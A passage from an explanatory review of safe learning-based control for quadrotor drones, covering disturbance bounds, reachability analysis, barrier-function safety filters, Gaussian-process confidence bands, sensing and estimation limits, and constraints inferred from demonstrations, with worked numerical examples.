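| Dynamics that stay the same | That old measurements still describe the aircraft | A new payload, a damaged rotor, a draining battery or changing wind |

The order is approximate because the assumptions concern different things and most methods need several at once. Such assumptions are difficult to verify before a robot operates, which Brunke and colleagues count among the field's open problems.

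### From an exact model to a bounded error

The earlier calculation for a drone under a 3-metre ceiling used an exact model. The drone was at 2.5 metres and rising at 3 metres per second, so it needed 0.46 metres to stop and had 0.5 metres left below the ceiling.

An updraught that accelerates the drone upwards at 2 metres per second squared (m/s²) reduces its deceleration from 9.81 to 7.81 m/s². The drone then needs 9/15.62 = 0.58 metres to stop, so it hits the ceiling. Engineers rarely know the updraught in advance, but they may be confident that it never exceeds some value, called a disturbance bound. This bound determines which states count as recoverable. The drone's state counts as recoverable if the bound is below 0.81 m/s². With a bound of 0.5 m/s², for example, the drone needs at most 0.48 metres to stop. With a bound of 2 m/s², the same state counts as unrecoverable even if the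 air is still.

A gust that exceeds the bound voids the guarantee, but a larger bound leaves the learner less room to explore. With a bound of 5 m/s², the drone would need 0.94 metres to stop. With a bound of 9.81 m/s², no climbing state would count as recoverable, because gravity might not slow the drone at all. Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017), in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, consider this trade-off between risk and conservatism inevitable, because no usable model can account for everything about a real vehicle.

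### A game against the worst wind

Braking distance is easy to calculate for a drone that only moves up and down. For more complicated motion, engineers can use Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, which finds the recoverable states by treating safety as a game between two players. One player chooses the commands, and the other chooses the disturbance, which at each moment can be the most harmful force that the bound allows.

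Let l(x) be the distance from state x to the nearest limit, with a negative value once the vehicle has broken it. The score of a flight is the lowest value that l reaches. The first player tries to make the score high and the second tries to make it low. The value V(x) is the score when both play perfectly from x onwards:

V(x) = max over commands, min over disturbances, of the lowest l along the flight

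If V(x) is zero or more, the vehicle can stay within its limits under any disturbance within the bound, because the controller can handle the worst one.

Under the ceiling, the worst disturbance is a constant updraught at the full bound D, and the best reply is to cut the thrust. For a climbing drone this gives

V = z_max − z − v²/(2(a − D))

which is the earlier barrier function with weaker braking. At 2.5 metres and 3 metres per second, with D = 2, V is −0.08. Even perfect braking could leave the drone 8 centimetres short of the room it needs.

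Most vehicles have no such formula, so a computer calculates V on a grid of states. It starts by setting V equal to l at every grid point. For each point, it then works out the best command and the worst disturbance over a short time step, and lowers V wherever the result is worse than before. It repeats this until the values settle.

The size of the grid limits the method. With 100 points for each dimension, height and climb speed need 10,000 grid points. Six dimensions need 10¹², and the twelve numbers that describe a quadrotor's full motion need 10²⁴. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge the problem and keep their examples small. They point to techniques that split a vehicle's motion into loosely connected parts and solve each separately. Brunke and colleagues mention a more scalable version of the method that its developers demonstrated on a ten-dimensional quadrotor tracking problem.

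Once the computer has calculated V, the drone only has to look it up in a table. While V is above zero, the learner may send any command. When V reaches zero, a safety controller takes over and sends the best command from the game. This works with any learning algorithm, including a model-free one, because only the safety controller needs the model.

### Learning the bound in flight

In 2012, Gillula and Tomlin combined reachability with online learning for a quadrotor that tracked a target on the ground. In 2014, Akametalu and colleagues added a way to learn the disturbance from flight data instead of assuming a pessimistic bound. Fisac and colleagues consolidated this work in 2017 and added an in-flight check of the disturbance bound.

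The difference between the drone's measured acceleration and the model's prediction is one sample of the disturbance in that state. From these samples, a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a prediction and an uncertainty for an unknown function, estimates the disturbance in other states. Its uncertainty is small near states the drone has visited and large far from them. The bounds for each state are the predicted disturbance plus or minus a multiple of the uncertainty, chosen so that the true value lies between them with a set probability, such as 95%.

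Recomputing V with a new bound can take seconds or minutes, which is too slow if the drone has just flown into unexpected wind. Between updates, the drone therefore keeps estimating the probability, given all measurements so far, that the disturbance in its present state lies within the bound. If the probability drops below a chosen minimum, the safety controller takes over, even if V is still well above zero.

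For example, suppose that when the computer calculated V, the disturbance had a 95% probability of being within the bound of ±2 m/s². New readings then move the estimate to 1.5 m/s², with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s², and the probability falls to 84%. If the required minimum is 90%, the learner must give up control until the drone reaches a state where the model is more reliable or has collected enough data to restore confidence.

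This check covers only the current state. A guarantee for the rest of the flight requires more, but the bound doesn't have to be correct everywhere. To leave the region where V is at least 0.3, for example, the drone has to cross the surface where V is exactly 0.3. Fisac and colleagues prove that if the bound is correct everywhere on one such surface, the safety controller can keep the drone inside it, even if the bound is wrong elsewhere. Calculating the probability for a whole surface is hard because the available numerical methods could handle only about 25 points at a time. Fisac and colleagues therefore offer the local check for real-time use, describing it as a useful heuristic, not a guarantee of safety for the whole flight.

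The researchers tested the framework on real quadrotors that had to stay between the floor and a height of 2.8 metres. The model had only two state variables, height and vertical speed. To find the model's constants, they put each drone on a scale and measured how much the reading dropped at different thrust settings. A separate on-board controller kept the drone steady sideways, and a motion-capture system measured its position.

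In the first experiment, the drone started in mid-air with an untrained controller and learned to follow a vertical path without crashing. In the second, it started with a cautious bound and enlarged its safe set as it gathered data. In the third, the researchers turned on a fan that the drone had not encountered before. The drone retreated from the disturbed air when it used the confidence check, but without the check the disturbance could drive it into the ground even though the safety controller was still running.

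These flights are strong evidence that a learner can start untrained and stay safe on a real drone if it is given the model and the limits. However, the safety analysis covered only vertical motion. A drone that also learns to tilt and move sideways would need a much larger grid.

### Growing a certified region

A barrier function avoids the grid of future outcomes, because it tests each command using only the vehicle's present state and rate of change. Wang, Theodorou and Egerstedt (2017), in *Safe Learning of Quadrotor Dynamics Using Barrier Certificates*, combine one with a learned disturbance. They assume that the motion has the form

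dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u + d(x)

Here f describes how the state changes by itself, g describes the effect of the command u, and d is unknown. Engineers call this system control-affine because u appears only in the term g(x)u. The barrier condition is then also linear in u, so a computer can quickly find the safe command closest to the one the learner proposed.

A Gaussian process supplies a prediction μ and an uncertainty σ for the unknown part. The method relies on a confidence band around the prediction:

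|d(x) − μ(x)| ≤ β·σ(x)

The factor β sets the width of the band. If the unknown function behaves as the Gaussian process assumes, β = 2 covers its true value in a given state with a probability of 95.5%, and β = 3 with 99.7%. The barrier test then allows for the worst value in the band:

∇h·(f + gu + μ) − β|∇h|σ ≥ −α·h

The first term is the predicted rate of change of the barrier function h, and the second subtracts a margin for what the drone does not yet know. As σ shrinks, more commands pass the test. The region grows in a loop:

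1. The drone starts with a small region that engineers have certified as safe.
2. It flies to the state in that region where σ is largest. A safety filter corrects any command that fails the test.
3. It measures its motion there and updates the Gaussian process.
4. The computer enlarges the region to include states that now pass, and the loop ends when the region stops growing.

A computer cannot test every state in a region, because there are infinitely many. Wang and colleagues assume that the dynamics vary smoothly, so if one state passes the test by a wide margin, nearby states pass too. The computer can therefore test a finite set of points, spaced more closely where the margin is smaller.

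The method was tested on a simulated quadrotor that had 1.4 times its modelled weight and flew in an unknown constant wind. The drone had to stay inside an egg-shaped space 1.2 metres high and 0.8 metres wide while it learned how fast it could fly up and down. A parameter in the barrier function controlled the permitted speed. Learning reduced this parameter from 6.3 to 0.6, which raised the highest permitted vertical speed at the centre of the space from 0.40 to 1.29 metres per second. The drone never left the certified region during learning.

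Gaussian processes also slow down as data accumulate, since the standard calculation takes eight times as long when the number of measurements doubles. Wang and colleagues kept only the 300 most relevant measurements and updated the previous result instead of starting over. This kept each calculation under 20 milliseconds, the time available for each decision when the system makes fifty a second.

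### When the model has the wrong mass

Mass is a good test of these methods because it changes with every payload. In simulation, Brunke and colleagues tested two quadrotor controllers whose starting model had 150% of the true mass and moment of inertia. Both used model predictive control, which plans a short sequence of commands, applies the first one and then plans again. One relied on the wrong model, while the other corrected it with a Gaussian process trained on 800 measurements, or 80 seconds of flight.

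The first version soon broke a position limit, because the model predicted too weak a response to thrust. At a thrust of twice its true weight, for example, the drone accelerates upwards at 9.81 m/s², but the model, which assumes a heavier drone, predicts only 3.27 m/s². The corrected version stayed within the limit, with a margin that depended on its 95% confidence interval. The test shows how well a learned correction can work once the data exist, but not how to collect the data safely, because the training took place before the test.

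Planning several steps ahead also makes the confidence band less reliable. Brunke and colleagues explain that a Gaussian uncertainty does not stay Gaussian when it passes through nonlinear dynamics, so planners have to approximate how it spreads. Those approximations can lead to more safety violations than the stated probability allows.

The equation that Wang and colleagues use also cannot fully describe the error from a wrong mass, because its error term, d(x), depends only on the state, and this error depends on the thrust command too. If a drone has a mass of 1 kilogram but its model assumes 0.8, a thrust of 9.81 newtons produces 2.45 m/s² less acceleration than predicted. Doubling the thrust doubles the error, and there is no error at zero thrust. Wang and colleagues' simulated drone stayed safe anyway, but their guarantee does not strictly cover this kind of error.

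*Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation*, from July 2026, addresses this weakness with SafeCARL, which learns corrections to both the effect of the command and the rest of the motion, and keeps both in control-affine form. This keeps the safety filter fast. It took 0.44 milliseconds in the quadrotor test, compared with 3.27 milliseconds for a version without that structure.

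SafeCARL also replaces the Gaussian confidence band with adaptive conformal prediction, which adjusts a safety margin as the prediction errors change. After each step, the method compares the predicted value of the barrier condition with the actual value. It then chooses a margin large enough to cover most of the errors so far, and a command has to pass the barrier test by at least that margin.

The simulated quadrotor had this mass error, 0.8 instead of 1, and an unmodelled wind that varied with position. The versions the researchers compared differed in how far they broke the limits as well as how often. Without the margin, the lowest value of h averaged −0.03, which would put a drone with no vertical speed about 5 centimetres above the 3.2-metre height limit. Without any safety constraint it averaged −0.26, or about 39 centimetres above the limit, so the barrier accounted for most of the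 improvement and the margin for the last few centimetres.

With the margin, the lowest h averaged 0.01, so the drone flew very close to its limit. The method's 98% success rate counts whole experiments, while its 2% target failure probability applies to each time step, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Adaptive conformal prediction is also designed to achieve an average error rate over a long run, but an aircraft may not survive its first large error. SafeCARL has so far flown only in simulation.

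### A limit on the number of unsafe flights

Some methods accept unsafe flights but limit their number. *Performance and safety of Bayesian model predictive control* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2020) assumes that engineers know the equations of motion except for some numbers, such as the strength of the wind at different heights, and that they supply a probability distribution for those numbers.

Before each flight, the algorithm draws one set of values from the distribution and plans as though they were correct. After the flight, it updates the distribution. The random draws make the drone explore, because an unlikely set of values leads to unusual commands. To add caution, the planner uses limits slightly tighter than the real ones and penalizes plans that exceed them.

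The safety result follows from making the penalty large. If every unsafe flight costs at least c in lost reward, the number of unsafe flights cannot be more than the total loss divided by c:

N_unsafe ≤ regret / c, rounded up

Wabersich and Zeilinger measure regret against a planner that knows the true values, and show that under their assumptions the regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of flights. If the bound allows 20 unsafe flights in the first 100, it allows about 200 in the first 10,000, so the permitted share falls from 20% to 2%. Engineers cannot bring the bound to zero by raising the penalty, because the penalty is part of the regret. The theorem bounds the expected number of violations, and it requires that a planner with the true values would respect the tighter limits on average.

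In a simulated search task, a drone had to find the most informative place to collect data while staying above a minimum height and within a maximum range, in strong winds that changed with altitude. Over 100 experiments, the method broke the limits more in the early flights than a planner that always used its current best estimate. Its exploration helped in later flights, when it stayed within the limits and its losses stopped growing, while the other planner's losses kept rising. This order is a problem for a real aircraft, which has to survive the early flights to benefit from the later ones.

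### The constant nobody can measure

The Gaussian confidence band is only as trustworthy as β. The percentages for β = 2 and β = 3 apply to one state at a time, and they treat the unknown function as a random draw from the Gaussian process. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, point out that a safety guarantee needs a band that holds in every state and at every time at once, for one fixed function. A formula that meets this standard is

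β = ‖d‖ + (R/s)·√(2·ln(det(I + K/s²)/δ))

R is a bound on the measurement noise, s is the noise level used in the Gaussian process, and K contains the similarities between the measured states, calculated with a formula called the kernel. The probability that the band ever fails is at most δ. Engineers can choose or estimate all of these, but ‖d‖ is harder. It is the norm of the unknown function in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, which measures how large and rough the function is with respect to the kernel.

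The norm is hard to know because it depends on the shape of the unknown force, so to choose β, an engineer would have to know the shape of a force that the drone is supposed to discover. Suppose the force is an updraught in one layer of air, with a bell-shaped profile that peaks at 2 m/s², and the kernel is the common bell-shaped one with a height of 1. If the updraught's profile is exactly as wide as the kernel, the norm is 2. If it is three-quarters as wide, the norm is about 2.5. Below about 71% of the kernel's width, the norm is infinite and the formula gives no usable band.

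The choice of β makes a large difference to the width of the band. Suppose the norm is 2 and the drone has taken 100 readings in almost the same state, with a noise level of 0.1 m/s² and δ = 1%. The formula then gives β = 7.3. Where the drone took its readings, σ is about 0.01, so the band is ±0.07 m/s². In a less familiar state with σ = 0.3, the band is ±2.2 m/s², compared with ±0.6 m/s² for β = 2. If the predicted disturbance there is zero, the drone half a metre below the ceiling counts as recoverable with the ±0.6 band but not with the ±2.2 band.

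Fiedler and colleagues study this problem in SafeOpt, a method for tuning controllers without trying unsafe settings. As far as they know, every implementation of SafeOpt and its variants replaced the proper β with a rule of thumb and so lost the theoretical guarantee. They first propose using a formula like the one above, but this still requires an upper limit on the norm. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) concludes that engineers currently cannot derive such a limit from the knowledge they usually have. It also cites numerical experiments in which an incorrect limit led to significant safety violations.

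Their second remedy, Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimization (LoSBO), removes the norm from the safety test. It needs a limit E on the noise and a limit L, called a Lipschitz constant, on how steeply the unknown function can change. If the drone measures a value y in one state, the true value in a state at distance r from that one is between y − E − L·r and y + E + L·r. LoSBO still uses the Gaussian process to help choose what to try next, but not to determine what is safe. In Fiedler and colleagues' simulated tests, LoSBO was safe and performed better than existing methods on several classes of functions.

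The same idea applies to the ceiling. Suppose the drone measured an updraught of 0.3 m/s² at a height of 2 metres, accurate to within 0.1 m/s². If the updraught can strengthen by at most 0.3 m/s² per metre, it stays below 0.81 m/s² up to the ceiling, and the drone rising at 3 metres per second from 2.5 metres can stop in time. If it can strengthen by 1 m/s² per metre, it could reach 1.4 m/s² at the ceiling, and the drone might not stop in time. An engineer can at least discuss L in physical units and compare it with measurements of real air, which is hardly possible with the norm.

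But L is still an assumption. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) objects that estimating a Lipschitz constant is about as difficult as estimating the norm, and instead uses data to deliberately overestimate the norm. *PACSBO* (2024) had already proposed estimating the norm from data, and notes that too high a value makes the method overly cautious and too low a value can make it unsafe. An estimate from data needs its own assumptions, because measurements from calm air cannot rule out a narrow jet of air in a place the drone has never visited. As with the two untried commands, the method needs outside information, here a smoothness constant.

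### When the aircraft changes

Even a correct smoothness constant helps only if the old data still describe how the aircraft flies. Most of these methods combine all their measurements as though the dynamics never changed. Brunke and colleagues list changing dynamics as an open challenge.

A Gaussian process with fixed settings gives no warning here, because its uncertainty depends only on where the drone took its measurements, not on what it measured. After 100 readings at hover, the band in the example above was ±0.07 m/s². If the drone then picks up a parcel that adds 20% to its mass, the thrust that previously kept it at hover lets it accelerate downwards at 1.6 m/s². The error is more than twenty times the half-width of the band, but σ has not changed.

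Fisac and colleagues suggest adding time as another input to the Gaussian process, so that old measurements gradually count for less. That suits slow changes, such as a draining battery. After a sudden change, such as an increase in weight, their confidence check can detect that the measurements no longer fit the bound and switch to the safety controller. But that controller still uses commands calculated for the lighter drone, and calculating new ones can take minutes.

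## What do the methods assume about the safety limits?

A safety guarantee requires correct limits as well as a correct model of the aircraft's motion. In the ceiling example, the limit had a simple formula (z ≤ 3 metres), the ceiling did not move, and the drone had exact measurements of its height and climb speed. Most of the guarantees described so far rest on the same assumptions. But nobody has a formula for the position of every branch in a wood, other aircraft move, and a satellite receiver's estimate of a drone's position can be wrong by metres. Even a perfectly known limit is awkward to enforce, because a drone's motors do not control its position directly.

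### How commands reach a position limit

A drone's thrust changes its position only by first changing its speed. The plain distance to the ceiling, b₀ = 3 − z, failed as a barrier function earlier because its rate of change, −v, does not contain the thrust. Differentiating again gives −u, where u is the vertical acceleration, which the thrust controls. A limit's relative degree is the number of times it must be differentiated before the command appears, so this limit has a relative degree of two.

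The barrier function in the first ceiling example avoided this problem because it already included the braking distance. For more complicated motion, the braking distance is hard to work out. High-order barrier functions offer a general recipe that starts from the position limit alone and applies the barrier condition twice:

b₁ = db₀/dt + α₁b₀ = −v + α₁(3 − z)

db₁/dt + α₂b₁ ≥ 0

Keeping b₁ at zero or above is the speed cap from the earlier example, with α₁ as the multiple. The second line stops b₁ from becoming negative, and substituting b₁ into it gives a limit on the acceleration:

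u ≤ α₁α₂(3 − z) − (α₁ + α₂)v

With both constants at 1.8 per second, a drone at 2 metres that is climbing at 1 metre per second must decelerate by at least 0.36 m/s². At 1.8 metres per second, the highest climbing speed allowed at that height, the minimum is 3.24 m/s².

The guarantee holds only if the drone starts below the ceiling and within the speed cap, so that b₀ and b₁ are both non-negative.

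### Why moving sideways takes four steps

Because a quadrotor has to tilt to move sideways, its commands take even longer to affect a sideways limit. A torque starts the rotation, and the rotation gradually tilts the thrust. Near hover, a small tilt θ (in radians) gives a sideways acceleration of about gθ, and a torque τ gives the tilt an angular acceleration of τ/I, where I is the moment of inertia. For the sideways position x, this means

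d⁴x/dt⁴ ≈ gτ/I

so the torque appears only after four differentiations. Suppose the motors can give the drone an angular acceleration of 50 radians per second squared. After a tenth of a second, it has tilted by 14 degrees but moved only 2 millimetres sideways.

Many earlier quadrotor filters approved an acceleration and left a separate controller, with no safety constraints, to tilt the drone and produce it. Liu, İdikut and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Critical Quadrotor Navigation Using Fourth-Order Control Barrier Functions*, warn that a large acceleration command can then demand a tilt that this controller cannot follow, and the drone may even flip. In that case, the safety guarantee would hold only for the simplified model.

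Liu and colleagues use a filter that chooses the torques itself. Thrust appears in the second time derivative of a position limit, but the torques first appear in the fourth, which also contains the first and second derivatives of thrust. The filter therefore chooses the second derivative of thrust together with the three torques, so that all four commands enter at the fourth derivative. The thrust is then recovered by integrating twice.

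With the filter, the drone never collided in 300 simulated environments with 12, 20 or 28 obstacles. It reached its goal in 261 of them and got stuck at the edge of an obstacle in the other 39, which is safe until the battery runs out. It also completed three real flights among nine cylindrical obstacles without a collision. At the tightest point, the squared distance from an obstacle's centre exceeded the squared radius of its safety boundary, which included a margin for the drone's own size, by only 0.003 square metres. For obstacles of this size, that leaves a gap of about 5 millimetres or less. The paper gives 5.5 centimetres, which is the square root of 0.003. The filter was given every obstacle's position, and a motion-capture system measured the drone's state 240 times a second.

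### When no command passes the test

A filter can also become infeasible, which means that no available command satisfies its conditions. Suppose a designer wants to let the drone climb faster and raises both constants in the ceiling condition to 4 per second. One metre below the ceiling, the speed cap is then 4 metres per second. At that speed the condition requires the drone to slow down by 16 m/s², but a level drone with ordinary propellers can slow down by at most 9.81 m/s², so the filter is infeasible. The drone could still stop below the ceiling, since full braking would take 0.82 metres. But the filter's guarantee no longer holds, and the designer has to decide beforehand what the drone should do in this situation.

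*Barrier-Based Safety Filtering for Quadrotor Flight in Cluttered Environments under Acceleration Limits* (Rahmadiansah, 2026) studies this problem for a drone flying at constant height among circular obstacles. With one obstacle nearby, the filter can check feasibility directly by comparing the acceleration that the barrier condition requires with the strongest available acceleration away from the obstacle. With several obstacles, the drone may be able to meet each condition alone but not all of them at once, because they require it to accelerate in conflicting directions. A small calculation can detect this conflict at each moment, but the safety proof assumes that an acceptable command will exist throughout the flight.

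Simulations with three obstacles show how much safety depends on that assumption. With a maximum acceleration of 0.5 m/s², the filter found no acceptable command at 352 of the recorded time steps. The simulation then used the original command, clipped to the acceleration limit, and the drone passed within 30 centimetres of an obstacle's centre, well inside the obstacle. When the limit was raised to 0.75 m/s², the filter found an acceptable command at every step, and the drone stayed outside the safety boundaries, by as little as a millimetre. The unsafe flight followed its planned path more closely than the safe one, with a typical error of 0.40 metres rather than 0.83, because it did not make the necessary detours. Rahmadiansah suggests flying slower, reacting to obstacles earlier or providing more acceleration, but the filter could still fail to find an acceptable command, though this would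 be less likely.

Yago Nieto and Colombo (2026) show in *Feasibility and Singularity in High-Order Safety-Critical Control for Quadrotor UAVs* that infeasibility in a group of drones can have two separate causes. First, if two level drones approach each other at the same height, changing their thrust cannot push them apart, because their thrust points at right angles to the line between them. Second, the limits may conflict, as when a drone has enough thrust to avoid either of two neighbours but not both at once. For this second problem, they derive the largest safety margin that one set of thrusts can give to every pair of drones. If this margin is negative, no set of thrusts meets every limit.

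In one simulation, three drones crossed paths with a required separation of 0.8 metres. Without a filter, the closest pair came within 0.3 metres of each other. A filter that controlled only thrust became infeasible while the drones were still 1.67 metres apart. Thrust could still affect the distance between every pair, so the filter failed because the limits conflicted. A filter that also controlled torques completed the manoeuvre with a minimum separation of 0.82 metres. This filter's guarantee also assumes that it stays feasible.

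*Universal Barrier Functions for Safety and Stability of Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025) takes another approach and includes the motor limits in the barrier function itself. In its quadrotor simulation, the commands stayed within these limits only when the barrier included them. Backup barrier functions instead use a prediction of how the drone would fly under a fallback controller, so that an acceptable command is always available.

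### Limits the drone has to sense

A drone that has no map discovers its limits as it flies, and it must be able to stop within the distance it can see. Let R be the sensing range, T the delay between seeing an obstacle and starting to brake, and a the braking deceleration. The drone can stop in time if

vT + v²/(2a) ≤ R

With a range of 5 metres, a delay of 0.1 seconds and braking at 5 m/s², the highest speed from which the drone can stop within range is 6.6 m/s. At that speed, it covers 0.66 metres before it starts to brake and 4.34 metres while braking. The table shows what happens when one of these values changes and the others stay the same.

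| Change | Fastest recoverable speed (m/s) |
|---|---|
| None | 6.6 |
| Range readings up to 0.5 m too long | 6.2 |
| Delay of 0.2 s | 6.1 |
| Braking that builds up gradually | 5.4 |
| Range of 2.5 m | 4.5 |
| Obstacle approaching at 3 m/s | 4.2 |

Halving the sensing range lowers the safe speed far more than doubling the delay does. *RADAR Perception for Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance onboard small-scale Quadrotor UAVs* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for drones that dodge obstacles instead of stopping. At the short ranges it considers, the time needed to move aside matters more than the sensor's delay, so radar helps mainly by preserving the sensing range in poor visibility. Dodging also takes longer than simple formulas suggest. *Learning High-Speed Flight in the Wild* (2021) notes that an earlier speed limit for avoiding an obstacle treats the robot as a point and ignores the time a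 quadrotor needs to rotate. The last row of the table is also optimistic, because a stopped drone is still in the approaching obstacle's path.

The relevant range is the distance at which the sensor always detects an obstacle, not the furthest distance at which it sometimes does. *Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (2023) therefore assumes that there may be an obstacle just beyond the guaranteed detection distance. *SEAMLiS* (2026), a method for teams of robots exploring with limited vision, defines a worst-case braking distance long enough to stop from any permitted speed. A drone with a top speed of 10 metres per second and the braking above would need 10 metres to stop, twice the distance it can see.

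*Aero-VPA* (2026), a controller for fast flight, calculates this kind of speed cap during flight. It allows for range errors and for a gradual start to braking, which makes the braking distance 50% longer than in the simple formula. If the drone is heading outside its camera's view, or if too many depth readings are invalid, the cap drops to a fixed value. The safety argument assumes that the obstacles are stationary, that the range error and the delay have known upper limits, and that the drone can follow the planned braking.

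A moving limit changes the barrier condition, because h can fall even if the drone stays still. Suppose the 3-metre ceiling is the underside of a platform being lowered at 0.5 metres per second. The drone at 2.5 metres, rising at 3 metres per second, then approaches it at 3.5 metres per second. It needs 0.62 metres to stop approaching and has only 0.5, so a state that would be recoverable under a fixed ceiling is unrecoverable.

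*Time-Varying Soft-Maximum Barrier Functions for Safety in Unmapped and Dynamic Environments* (2024) replaces the fixed formula with a barrier function that changes over time. At regular intervals, a simulated quadrotor measures the distance and direction of nearby surfaces and uses these measurements to update the function. It detects only unobstructed surfaces within its range and field of view. SHERPA, an exploration method by Mannucci and colleagues, requires even less and relies on a signal that warns of nearby danger.

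### When the drone misjudges its own position

A drone estimates its position and speed from imperfect sensors, and most controllers treat the estimate as exact. *Estimation-Aware Control on Quadrotor State Manifolds via Anisotropic Covariance Filtering* (2026) explains that when the estimate becomes unreliable, the controller corrects for estimation error as if it were real movement. Its method weakens these corrections as uncertainty grows. In tests with badly degraded estimates, this reduced drift from the planned path by 24%. The method makes the flight steadier but does not prove that the drone stays within any limit.

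A proof needs a known bound on the estimation error. Suppose the drone under the ceiling estimates its height as 2.5 metres, correct to within 3 centimetres, and its climb speed as 3 metres per second, correct to within 0.1. In the worst case it has 0.47 metres left below the ceiling and needs 0.49 to stop, so it must treat the state as unrecoverable. Planning for the worst case is simple here because braking is the right response to every state within those error bounds.

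An obstacle straight ahead is harder to avoid when the drone's position is uncertain, because steering left is best if the drone is slightly left of the obstacle's centre, and steering right is best if it is slightly right. Rober, Jia and How (2026), in *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error*, find that filters that look for one command that is safe in every possible state become too cautious here. With filters that test only the estimated state and add a margin, drones tend to collide as the error grows.

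Their compromise splits the barrier condition into two parts. It assumes the worst state within the error bound for the part that does not depend on the command, and uses the estimated state for the part that describes which way the command pushes the drone. This lets the drone commit to one side. If the estimate is wrong enough, the command may still push the wrong way, but a quick calculation afterwards can confirm that a particular command was safe for every possible state. A second version replaces the worst-case calculation with a neural network, which is faster and less cautious but has no formal guarantee.

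Both versions prevented collisions in simulations that included a quadrotor. Rober and colleagues tested only the neural version on hardware, using a four-legged robot. The robot crossed an obstacle field despite errors in its position estimate that made it collide when it used a standard barrier filter.

Researchers at Hong Kong Polytechnic University applied the idea of uncertain states to a policy that was still learning. In December 2025, Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *Learning Safe, Optimal, Real-Time Flight Interaction with Deep Confidence-enhanced Reachability Guarantee*, trained a simulated drone to fly through a fast-moving, rotating gate with noisy observations. Training worked as follows:

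1. The policy chose when the drone should pass through the gate, and in what state.
2. A model predictive controller planned a flight to match, looking five seconds ahead.
3. A safety check surrounded the planned path with the states the drone might actually reach, given the noise. A second neural network estimated how uncertain they were.
4. If this region overlapped an obstacle, the algorithm stopped the attempt and gave the policy a penalty. Otherwise the drone flew.

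The method averaged about 69 collisions over 300 training episodes. The four comparison methods had between 92 and 178, and the worst of them combined reinforcement learning with a barrier function. In tests after training, the drone avoided a collision in 99.87% of flights and reached its goal in 96.6%. At the highest noise level, it avoided a collision in 99.6% of flights (498 of 500).

These results show that checking a plan against uncertainty makes training safer, but 69 collisions are far more than the word "guarantee" in the title implies. The calculation assumes that sensor errors average zero and follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution whose spread is known or can be estimated. A sensor that always reads half a metre too far to one side breaks this assumption, and the surrounding region could then fail to contain the drone's true position. The safety check also relies on a network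 that is still learning. Zhang and colleagues tested the method only in simulation.

### Inferring limits from demonstrations

Some limits are hard to write down or sense, such as how far a drone may tilt while carrying a fragile parcel. A skilled pilot's flights may reveal them. If the pilot normally takes the shortest route but flies around an area that looks empty, there is probably a reason to avoid that area.

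Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty*, turn this into a calculation. Let c be the cost that the pilot tries to keep low, such as abrupt changes in position, and let g be a limit that the flight must keep at or below zero. If no small permitted change would make the flight cheaper, then, leaving out the terms for the drone's dynamics and other known limits,

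∇c + λ∇g = 0, with λ ≥ 0 and λg = 0

The symbol ∇ stands for how a quantity changes as the path changes. Where the flight does not touch the limit, λ is zero, so small changes to the path cannot lower the cost. Where it does touch, λ can be positive, which means the limit rules out a path with a lower cost. Engineers normally know the limits and solve for the flight, but Chou and colleagues start with the flights and search for limits that would make all of them optimal in this sense.

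In the quadrotor test, the algorithm recovered 23 numbers from six demonstrations. Ten described the positions and sizes of two buildings, twelve set the permitted range of attitudes and turning rates, and one limited the strength of the commands. The calculation took 19.4 seconds on a laptop. The algorithm began with one box-shaped building and added a second when no single box was consistent with the flights. It did not require the exact weights the demonstrator gave to the different parts of the cost function.

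Chou and colleagues infer the safety limits from demonstrations, and count a state as safe only if every set of limits that fits the demonstrations allows it. They prove that the inferred safe set lies inside the true one if the demonstrations are optimal and the general form of the limits is correct. A controller still has to work out which states in the inferred set are recoverable, because an aircraft can be within the limits now and still be unable to avoid breaking them later.

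The method makes demanding assumptions about the demonstrator. A computer, not a human pilot, produced the six flights by solving the optimization problem. Chou and colleagues got good results with human demonstrations for a robot arm, but their proof does not cover imperfect demonstrations. The algorithm also needs the exact equations of motion, and the calculation grows with each demonstration. Checking whether one quadrotor state was safe took 27 to 43 seconds on average, so this must be done before take-off.

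Demonstrations also provide little information about limits that the pilot never approaches. In a two-dimensional example, a line with no thickness could explain the paths around a box just as well as the box itself, so the algorithm could not declare any area safe or unsafe. The same happened in another example, in which the algorithm allowed for a demonstrator who might prefer longer paths, because a detour then no longer proved that anything was in the way.

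A second 2020 paper by the same researchers, *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations*, describes a method that keeps all the limits that fit the demonstrations and gives each a probability. The drone plans a flight that is likely to satisfy them and updates the probabilities with what it senses on the way. In tests with only one demonstration, a simulated quadrotor carrying a payload of unknown weight broke 0.54 limits per task on average, compared with 9.10 for a planner that avoided only the areas known to be unsafe. The drone detected violations with bump and torque sensors, so it learned partly by breaking limits.

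In a simulated maze, where the drone's laser sensor had a range of 2 metres, Chou and colleagues added a rule against entering states from which a collision was inevitable. They calculated these states with a simplified model of the drone. The flights required an average control effort of 1.28, compared with 6.29 for a planner that had to satisfy every possible limit. But the probabilities cover only the kinds of limit that the designers considered. In a test with a simulated robot arm, the arm hit a box that no candidate limit included, and the algorithm added a second obstacle to its description only after the collision.

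## Must a safe controller be available from the start?

Even with a good model of the aircraft and correct limits, a learner can reach a state where it cannot identify a safe command. Most safe-exploration methods prepare for this by giving the learner a controller that already works, even if poorly. The learner can then explore as long as that controller could still take over in time. A few methods try to do without one, but in simulation they have either failed often on a harder task or relied on extremely frequent measurements.

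### A way back from every critical state

In 2008, Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues, in *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, set out an early scheme for exploring with a fallback controller. They had industrial plants in mind, where a basic controller often exists before anyone tries reinforcement learning. In their scheme, a step is fatal if its reward falls below a threshold, and states fall into three groups:

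- A supercritical state is unrecoverable.
- A critical state is recoverable, but at least one action would be fatal or lead to a supercritical state.
- In a safe state, no single action can do either.

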